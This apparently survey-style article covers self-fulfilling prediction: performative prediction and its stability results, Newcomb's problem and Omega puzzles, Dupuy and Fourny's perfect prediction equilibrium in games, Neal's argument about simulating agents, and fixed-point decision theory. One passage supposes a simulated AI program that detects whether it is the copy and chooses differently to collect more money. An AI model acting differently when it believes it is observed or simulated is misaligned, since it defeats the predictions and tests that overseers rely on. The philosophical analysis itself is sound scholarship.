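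A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its own use produces. Retraining leaves such a model unchanged, so it is a fixed point. A model is performatively optimal if it does best when each model is judged on the data that it would itself produce. In the penalty example, 60 per cent is stable and 100 per cent is optimal. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stable models are easier to find and certify. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that this is because current data are enough to check stability, whereas optimality depends on how people would have responded to other models.

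Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt proved that retraining leads to a unique stable model if a quantity now written ρ is less than 1. ρ measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, relative to how sharply the penalty rises as the model moves away from the best one. For a single forecast with a squared penalty, ρ is the steepness of the response. In both elections ρ was 0.5, so each correction halved the remaining error.

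If ρ is above 1, stable models may exist but be very hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding one is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Such an equilibrium always exists in a finite game if players may randomise, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. The difficulty comes from having to get many numbers right at once. With only one number, a forecaster could announce 50 per cent, then try a higher number if the result was higher or a lower one if it was lower, halving the remaining range each time. Ten trials would narrow the range to about a tenth of a percentage point, but a real election can't be repeated under the same conditions.

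Other results avoid the need for continuity by letting the forecaster randomise. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows how to find randomised forecasts that match outcomes on average, however people respond. Farina and Perdomo extend the idea to mixtures of models. In their example of a response with no fixed point, an event happens if the forecast is 50 per cent or less and fails to happen otherwise. Retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent for ever. But if the forecaster tosses a coin to decide between announcing 50 and 51 per cent, the event happens about half the time, and no single fixed forecast would have done much better on the same outcomes.

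This is much weaker than being right on each occasion. Anyone who hears the forecast knows that the event will happen if it is "50 per cent" and won't if it is "51 per cent". Perdomo acknowledges the general problem and shows that a predictor can pass demanding tests of this kind while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

Randomising also requires the forecaster to try out several models, which is difficult for a company that can release only a few dozen a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo give a method that needs fewer trials, roughly d log(1/ε) for a model with d adjustable parameters and an error of ε. When ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model, so the forecaster no longer has to randomise.

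### Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent

When both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, the agent's policy (what it would do in each case) determines how many forecasts would be correct and how much the agent can win.

| Policy | Number of correct predictions | Winnings when the predictor is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always one box | One | $1,000,000 |
| Always both boxes | One | $1,000 |
| One box only if it is full | Two | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
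| One box only if it is empty | None | The predictor is never right |

Brouwer's theorem does not help with the last policy, because there are only two possible forecasts, with none in between. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare such cases to drawing a map of an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and build the road to disprove it.

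*Fixed points and free will*, a post on LessWrong, suggests letting both sides use probabilities. Suppose the predictor announces a probability p that Ann will take one box, and Ann, still contrary, takes one box with probability 1 − p. An announcement of 50 per cent is correct. More generally, if Ann's probability depends continuously on the announced one, at least one announcement is correct by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

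A commenter on *fixed points and free will* objects that the theorem may fail for agents that are computer programs, because a program has to read a number as a string of digits. A program could look only at the first decimal place and take one box if that digit is below 5 and both boxes otherwise. Its response would jump at 50 per cent, and no announced probability would be correct. Even where a correct probability exists, the predictor must still either put in the million or leave it out, and if Ann really chooses at random with equal chances, it will be wrong about half the time.

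The third policy, taking one box only when it is full, causes a different problem because a predictor can be right every time whether it fills the box or leaves it empty. The agent will take one box and get $1,000,000 if it is full, and take both and get $1,000 if it is empty.

Demski and Garrabrant conclude that a powerful predictor can control an agent by choosing which of the consistent possibilities to announce, but that the agent can limit those possibilities by choosing how it would respond to each announcement. If an agent could commit in advance to always taking one box, only one forecast could be correct, and the agent would get the $1,000,000 that comes with it. It is harder to say whether an agent that actually saw an empty box should still leave the $1,000 behind.

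### Omega predicts that you will give it $5

In a simpler puzzle without boxes, Omega, who is honest and never wrong, tells you it has predicted that you will give it $5. Do you pay?

If Omega announces that you will pay, it follows from the story that you do, since otherwise Omega would have been wrong. But this doesn't give you a reason to pay. If you would refuse on hearing the announcement, a perfect predictor will not make it to you. Omega could truthfully make it to someone who has a reason to pay, perhaps because Omega offers $10 in return. Hearing the announcement is therefore evidence that you are the sort of person who would pay after hearing it.

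Suppose you would pay simply because Omega is always right. If Omega said that you would keep your money, you would keep it, and if it said that you would pay, you would pay. Both predictions would be correct, so if Omega wants money, it only has to announce that you will pay. It could also announce that you will pay $500 instead of $5, and the same reasoning would lead you to hand it over.

Omega cannot accurately predict payment from someone who would refuse to pay regardless of the prediction. It can stay accurate by predicting a refusal or by saying nothing. If it predicts payment anyway, it gets no money and is no longer a perfect predictor.

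## The view that players can all foresee how a game will end

In the examples so far, one predictor foresees what somebody else will do, but in a game the players themselves have to predict one another. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy asked how a game would end if every player foresaw the ending, knew that the others foresaw it too, and was free to act on that knowledge. The players could not all foresee an ending that one of them would then have a reason to prevent. The ending must therefore be a fixed point, meaning one that the players still bring about when they foresee it.

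Dupuy distinguishes two ways of thinking about time. In "occurring time", the past is fixed and the future branches, so earlier events would be the same whatever a player decides. In "projected time", the player treats the future as settled and the past as dependent on it. If Mary were going to act differently, Peter would have foreseen this and acted differently himself, even though her choice doesn't cause his earlier move.

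Dupuy (1994), in *Temps et rationalité*, found a similar attitude behind behaviour that others call irrational, such as spending more on a project because it has already lost money. In each case, agents credit themselves with power over the past and observe themselves as if from outside. Dupuy has also applied projected time to climate change, arguing that people will act urgently enough only if they regard the catastrophe as a real future event. This case is harder to describe as a fixed point, since a forecast of catastrophe would be false if it led people to prevent the catastrophe.

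### The assurance game

*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) turned the idea into a method for working out how a game will end. Its simplest example is the assurance game. Peter moves first and can either stop or trust Mary, perhaps by sending her goods before she pays. If he trusts her, she can reciprocate or betray him.

| How the game ends | Peter gets | Mary gets |
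|---|---|---|
| Peter stops | 0 | 0 |
| Peter trusts Mary and she betrays him | −1 | 2 |
| Peter trusts Mary and she reciprocates | 1 | 1 |

Game theorists usually solve such games by backward induction, which starts from the last choice. Mary would rather have 2 than 1, so she would betray Peter. Peter foresees this and stops, because 0 is better than −1. This solution is the game's subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of plans in which each player's plan is the best reply to the others' from every point in the game, including points the players never reach. Peter and Mary both get 0, although both would have preferred 1.

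Perfect prediction starts from the endings:

1. Suppose everyone foresees that Mary will betray Peter. Peter would then stop, and Mary would have no chance to betray him. Nobody can correctly foresee betrayal, so the players discard it.
2. Peter now compares the endings that remain. He gets 0 if he stops and 1 if he trusts Mary, so he trusts her.
3. Reciprocating is the only ending left for Mary, and they both get 1.

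Fourny and colleagues call the principle in step 1 preemption. At any point the game reaches, the players discard an ending if the player whose turn it is has another branch where every remaining ending is better for that player than that ending. Step 2 uses a principle of rational choice. The player takes a branch if every remaining ending in it is better for that player than every remaining ending elsewhere.

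Peter's option of stopping rules out betrayal even though he never stops. It can be true that he would stop if he foresaw betrayal, even if he never foresees it.

### The take-or-leave game

The same reasoning works in longer games. In the take-or-leave game, a referee puts dollars on a table one at a time, and Peter and Mary take turns deciding whether to take the money or leave it. Taking it ends the game. Fourny and colleagues adjust the payoffs so that the player who doesn't take the money also gets an amount that grows the longer the game lasts.

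| Dollars on the table | Player who can take them | What Peter gets if that player takes them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peter | 1 |
| 2 | Mary | 0 |
| 3 | Peter | 3 |
| 4 | Mary | 2 |
| 5 | Peter | 5 |

By backward induction, Mary would take four dollars rather than leave five for Peter. Peter would therefore take three and Mary would take two, so Peter takes the first dollar.

Players with perfect prediction discard the ending in which Mary takes two dollars and leaves Peter with nothing, because Peter would foresee it and take the first dollar instead. Every other ending after his first turn gives him more than one dollar, so he leaves the first dollar. Mary then leaves the two dollars, because the players have already discarded the ending in which she takes them. The same argument rules out Mary taking four, and Peter ends up with all five.

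Games like this also raise a problem for backward induction, which starts from what rational players would do with a lot of money on the table. If backward induction is right, rational players never let the game get that far. Robert Aumann proved that players who all know that they are all rational, and know that they know it, will follow backward induction. Robert Stalnaker denied this. According to Fourny and colleagues, Joseph Halpern showed that both were right, because they meant different things by saying that a player would be rational at a point the game never reaches. Perfect prediction involves no such claim because it leaves decisions at those points undefined, as Fourny's *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) explains.

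### What the theorem guarantees

Fourny and colleagues prove that every game of a certain kind has exactly one Perfect Prediction Equilibrium. The game must be finite, the players must be able to see all earlier moves, nothing may depend on chance, and no player may be indifferent between two endings. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, this result doesn't need continuity, because there are only finitely many endings to check:

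1. The player whose turn it is has a favourite among the remaining endings. It always survives, because no other branch can guarantee that player something better.
2. Suppose that endings survived in two branches. Take the survivor that the player likes least. Every survivor in the other branch is better for the player, who would go there instead, so preemption discards the least liked one after all. The survivors must therefore all lie in one branch.
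3. The player takes that branch, and the argument starts again with the next player. Since the game is finite, this process stops with a single ending.

The equilibrium is also Pareto-optimal, which here means that no other ending is better for both players. If another ending were better for both, a player must have discarded it because a different branch guaranteed that player something better. That player would then have had an even stronger reason to discard the equilibrium, yet neither player discarded it.

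Perfect prediction can lead to a Pareto-optimal outcome without benefiting both players. Fourny and colleagues examine every game with the same shape as the assurance game, in which each player ranks the three endings from 0 (worst) to 2 (best). Backward induction and perfect prediction give the same outcome in 15 of the 18 games. In the other three, Peter stops under backward induction, but under perfect prediction he trusts Mary and she reciprocates. Each cell below gives Peter's rank and then Mary's.

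| | Peter stops | Mary betrays | Mary reciprocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Second game | 1, 2 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Third game | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

In the second game, perfect prediction gives Mary her worst ending instead of her best. This is awkward for the theory, since its players should consider how others would have reacted to foreseeing a different choice. If Mary had been going to betray Peter, he would have foreseen it and stopped, which is what she wants. So by the theory's own conditional, she would do better as someone who betrays. Under the theory, she reciprocates because betrayal has already been ruled out as impossible, not because reciprocating serves her interests.

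Mary is in a similar position to the agent who pays Omega $5 just because Omega predicted it. If Mary could commit in advance to betraying Peter, he would stop and she would get her best ending.

### Players who choose at the same time

Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, extended the method to games where players choose simultaneously. Each player works out the highest payoff they can guarantee themselves. The players discard every outcome that gives anyone less than their guarantee, then recalculate the guarantees from the outcomes that remain. If exactly one outcome is left, Fourny calls it the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium.

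The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Peter's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Mary cooperates | Mary defects |
|---|---|---|
| Peter cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Peter defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each player treats the other's choice as fixed, defecting always gives a player 1 more, so both defect and get 1. In Fourny's method, defecting guarantees at least 1, so the players discard the two outcomes in which someone gets 0. In the two outcomes that remain, both players get 1 or both get 2. Cooperating now guarantees 2, so the players discard the outcome in which both get 1, and both cooperate.

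Douglas Hofstadter had reached the same answer in 1983 with an idea called superrationality. In a symmetric game, where the players have the same options and payoffs, perfect reasoners will all reach the same conclusion, so they only need to compare the outcomes in which everyone makes the same choice. A payoff of 2 is better than 1. Fourny's method doesn't use symmetry, so it also applies to players in different positions. If a symmetric game without ties has a Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium, that equilibrium is the same outcome that Hofstadter's reasoning gives.

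But the equilibrium may not exist. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. They get 0 each if both go straight and 2 each if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. Swerving guarantees at least 1, so the drivers discard the crash. Going straight then guarantees 3, but no outcome gives both drivers 3, so they discard every remaining outcome. Hofstadter's drivers would both swerve. On Fourny's assumptions, the game has no possible outcome, just as no announced prediction is right about an agent who always does the opposite of what is predicted.

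Fourny reports that about 9 million of 12 million sampled games with three options per player had an equilibrium. If there are no ties, a game has at most one equilibrium, and it is Pareto-optimal. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (Fourny, 2019) proves the same for games in which players may know only some of the earlier moves. Rewriting a sequential game as a table of simultaneous choices can still change the answer, because the table leaves out which decisions make others possible.

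### Mary's temptation

The obvious objection is that nothing stops Mary from taking the 2. She can see that Peter has already trusted her, and 2 is better for her than 1.

Fourny and colleagues answer that taking the 2 is inconsistent with Mary having a turn. If she were to take it, Peter would have foreseen this and stopped, so she would not have had a turn. They compare betrayal to a time traveller preventing their own birth. A rational Mary, in their sense, recognises the contradiction and does not let herself take the 2.

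This shows that a Peter who never errs will never trust a Mary who betrays him, but it does not give Mary a reason to reciprocate once he has trusted her. If she took the 2, the natural conclusion would be that Peter had misjudged her, not that she had never had a turn. In the assurance game, Mary does benefit from being someone who reciprocates, because otherwise Peter would stop and she would get 0, so she has a good reason to make a binding promise beforehand. Whether this benefit also gives her a reason to keep to the plan when she could safely break it is the same question that arises in the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem.

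Fourny and colleagues call their players "one-boxer-rational", but many one-boxers would betray Peter. Mary has already seen Peter's move when she chooses, so her choice gives her no evidence about it, and EDT recommends taking the 2, as CDT does.

### What each side assumes

Foresight alone does not rule out the ending in which Peter stops. Suppose everyone foresees that he will stop, and he believes that Mary would betray him if he didn't. He then stops, so the forecast is right. Ruling out that ending requires an assumption about what Mary would do if Peter trusted her.

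Backward induction assumes that Peter's move would have been the same whatever Mary chose, so his forecast could have been wrong. It also assumes that Mary would act rationally if she had a turn, even though she never gets one. The Perfect Prediction Equilibrium assumes that if Mary had chosen differently, Peter would have foreseen that too. This makes him correct in every possible case, which is a stronger condition than his actual forecast being certain to be right.

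The disagreement therefore depends on whether the past stays fixed when one imagines a different choice. Baczyk and Fourny (2021), in *Nashian game theory is incompatible with quantum physics*, argue that the past leading up to a different choice would also have been different, because that choice would have needed different causes. This doesn't mean that Mary can change the past. It also doesn't show that Peter would have noticed the difference, since her past could have differed in some detail of her brain that he knew nothing about.

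Fourny builds a decision theory on this assumption and argues that the theory is neither CDT nor EDT. Like Stalnaker's version of CDT, it uses the probabilities of conditionals, but Fourny gives "if the agent were to take one box, the box would be full" a probability of 1. In Newcomb's problem, the theory therefore values both acts as EDT does with a perfect predictor. The two theories differ in Mary's choice, where EDT recommends betrayal and Fourny's theory does not.

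Halpern and Rafael Pass make a weaker assumption. Their players believe that if one of them had acted differently, the others might have done so too, and would still have been rational. Unlike Fourny, Halpern and Pass do not assume that the player who acted differently would have been rational, or that the others would have foreseen the different action. A player then rejects a choice only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating can yield 2, more than the 1 that defecting guarantees, and defecting can yield 3, so these players may cooperate or defect.

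Fourny has since applied the assumption to physics. In 2011 Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner argued that no theory could predict measurements better than quantum theory does, if physicists choose what to measure independently of anything their choices could not have caused. Fourny proposes to drop that condition and look for a deterministic theory. *Spacetime games subsume causal contextuality scenarios* (2024) continues this programme. Even if the programme succeeded, it would show only that choices can be correlated with earlier events, which most two-boxers already accept.

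### Whether the players have to be perfect predictors

Fourny and colleagues point out that the players don't need perfect foresight, as long as they believe they have it. If Peter and Mary both believe this, they each get 1 and never discover that they might have been wrong. But they must both believe it, because if only Peter does, he trusts Mary and she takes the 2.

They also suggest that players who reject this kind of reasoning could use its results as the terms of a binding contract. That would work in the assurance game, where both players gain. In the second game in the table above, Mary would refuse to sign because she gets her best ending without a contract.

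Perfect foresight doesn't commit players to Dupuy's reasoning either. Istrate, Bonchiş and Bogdan (2024), in *Equilibria in multiagent online problems with predictions*, study people who must decide each day whether to rent equipment or help buy a shared licence. They include a version in which everyone perfectly predicts how much the others will pledge, though they call this assumption "hardly plausible in a practical context". Each person treats the predicted pledges as fixed and chooses the best response, as CDT recommends.

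Fourny (2018), in *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium*, calls the assumption that players know everything relevant "outrageously unrealistic". The paper conjectures that players cannot know one another's choices in every possible situation, be rational in all of them, and also draw every logical consequence of what they know. Fourny gives up the last condition. In the model, players reason less perfectly with each further departure from the actual outcome that they imagine, until they reach situations in which they regard anything as possible. The method needs these situations to start, because Peter and Mary must consider what would follow from betrayal before they can discard it, and players who had drawn every logical consequence would already know that betrayal was impossible.

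## The view that near-perfect prediction requires simulating the agent

Dupuy and Fourny stipulate that their players foresee one another, without describing how. Neal argues that the right choice depends on how the prediction is made. A predictor can be moderately accurate by sorting people into categories, and Neal thinks it rational to take both boxes against it. Neal argues that a predictor that is almost never wrong would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, and that even CDT then recommends taking one box.

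### Predicting from categories

Suppose a predictor sorts 1,000 people into two categories by facts such as age or education, and knows how many in each category would take one box. The figures below scale up one of Neal's examples.

| Category | People | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| B | 200 | 110 | 90 |

The obvious rule is to predict what most people in each category do. This rule correctly predicts 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73 per cent) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89 per cent). To be equally accurate about both groups, the predictor has to make some of its predictions at random. If it predicts one-boxing for everyone in B and a random 13.9 per cent of A, it predicts 77 per cent of each group correctly, the highest equal accuracy these categories allow.

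The predictor also needs to find out how people in each category choose. Asking them is unreliable, since people often act differently when the money is real. Neal suggests deceiving a sample of people into believing that they face a predictor with accuracy R, perhaps by bribing others to vouch for it, and recording what they do. If their choices make that accuracy unattainable, the predictor tries a lower figure on a new sample. It stops when it reaches a fixed point, an R that is achievable given the choices of people who believe in it. Neal concedes that 0.5 might be the only fixed point but thinks a higher one is quite likely.

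The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported a related experiment in 1992. They told 40 people that a program from MIT had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions. No such program existed, but 65 per cent of the participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. Neal points out that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose and tested the rule on the same 40 people.

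More detailed categories would probably improve accuracy. Twenty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a million categories, too many to sample one by one. But a statistical model in which attributes interact only in pairs has 231 parameters, so the predictor could estimate it from far fewer people.

Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor reaches 80 per cent accuracy by using church membership lists, library records or what people order in restaurants. These methods give the agent no influence over what is in the opaque box. But an agent who takes both boxes has evidence that it is empty, because whatever shaped this choice probably also shaped the choices of similar people in the predictor's data. Neal argues that two-boxing would be better by $1,000 whatever the true explanation was, so it is also better when the agent doesn't know the explanation. Ahmed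 rejects this inference and regards choosing with and without that knowledge as different problems, because the agent's choice is evidence about the box only until the agent learns the explanation.

### Why categories stop short

Category prediction relies on people resembling one another. To be right 99.99 per cent of the time, a predictor would also have to foresee the choices of people who keep changing their minds. In Neal's examples, the choice might depend on whether the person recalls a certain memory while deliberating, or on whether a pencil breaks during a calculation. Data about other people can't predict such events, because nobody else has the same brain. The predictor would have to measure this person's brain and simulate it, along with the room and the pencil.

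The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached a similar conclusion in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (November 2005). He imagines someone in front of the boxes whose mind wanders to a summer camp, a counsellor called Andrew and some hidden candy bars. The person counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. Since any memory might decide the choice like this, Aaronson calls predicting it "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can do it can also predict everything else about you.

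Readers of the post objected that the predictor has to foresee only one choice, which may involve only a small part of the brain, and that people don't have enough computing power to base a decision on just anything. These objections have some merit. A choice could depend on a childhood memory, but it usually doesn't, and someone who has defended two-boxing for 20 years is easy to predict.

Wolfgang, the reader who thought that only a small part of the brain might matter, added that if Aaronson's argument became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether each person accepted it. Nearly everyone who did would take one box, so the predictor would fill the box for all of them, and any of them would then get more by taking both. But the predictor would be wrong about anyone who accepted the argument and took both boxes anyway. To be accurate given either choice, it has to identify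 those people too, which means following their reasoning to the end. Neal's claim is strongest for this kind of predictor, when people have plenty of time to reconsider.

### The choice when you may be the simulation

In 1979 David Lewis called simulation the best possible method of prediction. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, points out that Lewis didn't consider what this would mean for the agent. Neal argues that if the simulation is detailed enough to be conscious, the agent can't tell whether they are the original person or the simulation.

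Suppose Ann is in front of the boxes. A simulated Ann would have the same memories, see the same boxes and go through the same reasoning. If Ann pinched herself to prove that she is real, the simulated Ann would do the same. If she is the original, the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill it or leave it empty. The table shows what the original Ann receives in each case.

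| | Ann is the original, box full | Ann is the original, box empty | Ann is the simulation, original takes one box | Ann is the simulation, original takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Ann takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing no longer does better in every column. It is $1,000 better if Ann is the original, but $1,000,000 worse if she is the simulation. Let s be her probability of being the simulation. Under CDT, the expected gain from one-boxing is

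1,000,000s − 1,000(1 − s)

Neal sets s at 1/2 because nothing Ann knows favours either possibility, which makes the gain $499,500. One-boxing is better whenever s is greater than 1/1,001.

EDT also recommends one-boxing, by a margin of $999,000 × R. For a nearly perfect predictor, this is about twice the margin under CDT, because under EDT Ann's choice is also evidence of what the other Ann does. Neal argues that because both theories recommend one-boxing against a nearly perfect predictor, the appeal of doing so is no reason to prefer EDT.

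The method of prediction matters more here than its accuracy. Neal mentions a predictor whose simulation is excellent but whose careless assistant sometimes fills the box wrongly. If the assistant makes a mistake 30 per cent of the time, R is only about 0.7. One-boxing by the simulated Ann still raises the chance of a full box from 30 to 70 per cent, so with s = 1/2, CDT favours one-boxing by $199,500. If a predictor reached the same accuracy by using categories, CDT would favour two-boxing by $1,000.

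Neal also answers the argument that a friend who can see into the box would always signal "both". If Ann is the simulation, there may be no friend, and a friend who understood the situation would advise taking one box. The second point holds only if the friend is also unsure whether Ann is real or simulated. A friend who knew the box was real would still signal "both", but Ann doesn't know whether she is the one receiving that advice.

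### Several unreliable simulations

A predictor that can't measure a brain exactly might run several simulations with different random details and go by the majority. Neal works out the case of three. Suppose the original and each simulation independently take one box with probability p. The probability that at least two of the simulations take one box is

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the original's average winnings are

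1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p)

The average is highest when p is about 0.99983. The original then receives $1,000,000.08, which is eight cents more than it would receive by always taking one box.

The extra money comes from the majority rule. At this value of p, each Ann takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times. When the original does so, she collects an extra $1,000, which is worth about 17 cents per game on average. The box is empty only if at least two simulations take both boxes in the same game, which is rare, so the average loss is only about 8 cents. With a single simulation, the box would be empty whenever that simulation took both boxes, and always one-boxing would be best.

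Ann reaches the same value of p from her own position. She has a 1/4 chance of being the original, in which case one-boxing costs $1,000. She has a 3/4 chance of being a simulation, but her choice then matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Her expected gain from one-boxing is

3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − 1/4 × 1,000

This is zero when p is about 0.99983. If Ann were sure that all the others would take one box, her own vote could not change the majority, and she would do better by taking both boxes. EDT gives the same answer if, as Neal assumes, her evidence about the others comes from the probability she settles on and not from the outcome of her own random process.

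Neal concludes that we should not think of the original and the simulations as one person who must always make the same choice. But randomising prevents the predictor from being accurate for both choices. If the original happens to take both boxes, the opaque box is almost certainly full and the prediction is wrong. Under Nozick's rule, a predictor that foresaw the randomising would leave the opaque box empty.

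### Concern, consciousness and the rules

Aaronson returned to Newcomb's problem in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, and a reader asked what the simulated person finds on opening the box. Another replied that the predictor already has the information it needs by then and could end the simulation. If it does, the simulated person will never spend any money, so her choice makes no difference to her if she cares only about herself. She should then decide as if she were the original, and CDT recommends taking both boxes.

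Neal finds such indifference bizarre and doubts that it is coherent. The simulated Ann thinks almost exactly like the real one and is never sure she isn't her. People also change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me", and not about people who closely resemble her, would have no reason to care about her own future self. Aaronson simply assumes that the simulated person wants the real one to earn as much as possible.

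Ann needs to care only a little about the original. Suppose that if she is the simulation, she values a dollar for the original c times as much as a dollar for herself. With s = 1/2, one-boxing is better if c is more than 0.001. In Neal's earlier version, Ann can also plan to give the money to charity, so that both Anns want the same thing. But a completely selfish agent could still take both boxes without misapplying CDT.

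The argument also relies on functionalism, the view that whether something has a mind depends on how it works, not on what it is made of. If functionalism is false, the simulation might be a philosophical zombie, which behaves like a person but experiences nothing. Ann knows that she has experiences, so she would know that she was the original. Neal would then treat the prediction like one based on categories and take both boxes. The zombie would go through the same steps and also "take" both, so Ann would find the opaque box empty.

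She doesn't have to be convinced of functionalism, though. If she thinks the simulation has a 2 per cent chance of being conscious, and that if it is, she is equally likely to be the real Ann or the simulated one, then s is 0.01 and one-boxing is still better by $9,010.

Another objection is that this is no longer Newcomb's problem. Neal's own conditions require participants to be sure about the set-up, including that the predictor filled the box before they chose, and Ann isn't sure of that. Neal accepts that one could rule out the case on these grounds, but says that no Newcomb problem with near-perfect accuracy would then be possible. Neal also sets aside the more worrying possibility that someone who knows such simulations exist might doubt whether there is any original participant or any money.

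### Whether anyone could copy a brain

In classical physics, one could in principle measure every molecule in Ann's body and room without disturbing her, then calculate what she will do. Quantum physics doesn't allow this, because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state (the no-cloning theorem). An imperfect copy might still be good enough if thinking depends only on larger features of the brain. Neal suspects that a close, conscious copy is possible in principle, but that some people's copies would have a significant chance of choosing differently from them.

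*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson 2013) leaves open whether a machine could scan and predict a brain. Known physics is compatible with this, but also with chaos or the limits of quantum measurement preventing it. Aaronson still favours one-boxing if the predictor exists, because the person and the simulation are "tethered together" and share common interests. But copying people raises awkward questions, such as what should happen to the original on Earth if a machine sends you to Mars by building a copy of you there. Such puzzles would disappear if nobody could copy a mind, but Aaronson insists that this isn't evidence that nobody can.

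In the blog discussion, Aaronson suggested that quantum randomness need not matter, because the predictor only has to know the probability p that Ann takes one box and fill the box with that same probability. Her average winnings are then 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which is highest when she always takes one box. But Neal notes that such a predictor may be right only half the time. This happens when p is 1/2, because the forecast and the choice are then like two separate coin tosses. A predictor that knows only the probabilities therefore preserves the conflict between EDT and CDT, but it need not be nearly perfect.

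### Predicting a computer program

Predicting a deterministic program avoids the difficulties of copying a brain. Neal describes an artificial intelligence that runs on an ordinary digital computer, in an artificial environment with no input from outside. A predictor can copy the program and its environment, run both on a faster machine and learn the choice in advance. The prediction will be perfect unless the hardware fails.

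The copy is certain to match the original only if the predictor keeps everything that affects the choice the same, including the code, the contents of memory, every input and the output of any random-number generator. If the program takes one box whenever the clock shows an even number of seconds, the predictor also has to give the copy the time that the original will see. The program must not be able to tell whether it is the copy, because it could then take one box as the copy and both as the original, and collect $1,001,000. Finally, the program must not have enough computing power to simulate the predictor and defy it.

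Some programs can be predicted without running them in full. If a program performs a billion calculations, ignores the results and takes one box, a predictor can foresee this by reading the last line of code. It might also prove that a more complicated program takes one box whatever its inputs are, or use a simplified model that leaves out everything irrelevant to the choice. Turing's result on the halting problem implies that no single method of this kind works for every program, but the predictor may only need a method that works for the programs it has to predict.

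Neal thinks that anyone who proposes accurate prediction without simulation or backward causation should at least hint at how it would work. Proofs and simplified models can predict some programs this way, but nobody has shown how they could predict a person who keeps changing their mind. A predictor that uses these methods may not create a second conscious agent, in which case Neal's reason for one-boxing under CDT no longer applies. In the blog post, Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, so even a proof that did this would count as a copy of you. But the definition doesn't show that a proof has experiences, or that an agent should wonder whether they are inside one.

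A reader named Boaz compared a person's free choice to choosing which program to run and then giving it to the predictor. Whoever makes that choice should pick a program that takes one box, even under CDT, because the code causes the forecast. It is harder to say what a program should do once it is running. Neal doubts that the right answer for people automatically applies to a running program, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would contain two conscious beings or one. The same question arises for a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch errors. If there is only one being, it makes little sense to ask how likely the program is to be the copy, even though the same code produces both the forecast and the choice.

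## Whether an agent can choose among beliefs that make themselves true

When several announced predictions would all come true, the predictor decides which one to make. People are sometimes in a similar position with their own beliefs. In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a case called Leap, in which Bob is about to jump across a chasm and confidence improves his chance of success. If his degree of belief that he will make it is x, his chance of making it is also x, so being 90 per cent confident gives him a 90 per cent chance. His confidence would match his chance whatever value x took, so the evidence doesn't determine how confident he should be.

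The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* gives a more familiar example. People who think they are competent may work at improving and become more competent, while those who think they are incompetent may not try and so get worse.

### Fixed-point decision theory

Under fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), agents like Bob should choose the self-fulfilling belief that serves them best. Scott Garrabrant named the theory and Abram Demski wrote it up. Most decision theories start from a probability distribution p, which gives a probability to everything the agent has a view about. FixDT starts from a function b that takes a distribution and returns a distribution. b(p) gives the probabilities the agent thinks things would actually have if it believed p. If its beliefs had no influence on the world, b would return the same distribution for every p.

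The agent has to settle on a distribution p that meets two conditions:

1. b(p) = p, so the agent's beliefs match what it thinks would happen if it held them.
2. Among all the distributions that meet the first condition, p gives the highest expected utility.

In Leap, b(x) = x, so every degree of confidence meets the first condition. If Bob values reaching the other side at 10 and falling at −10, his expected utility is 10x − 10(1 − x) = 20x − 10, which is highest when x = 1. Under FixDT, Bob should therefore be certain that he will make it, which would make his success certain.

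Accuracy alone would not lead Bob to choose certainty of success over certainty of falling. Under the squared penalty used to score forecasts, his expected penalty is x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x), which is zero in both cases.

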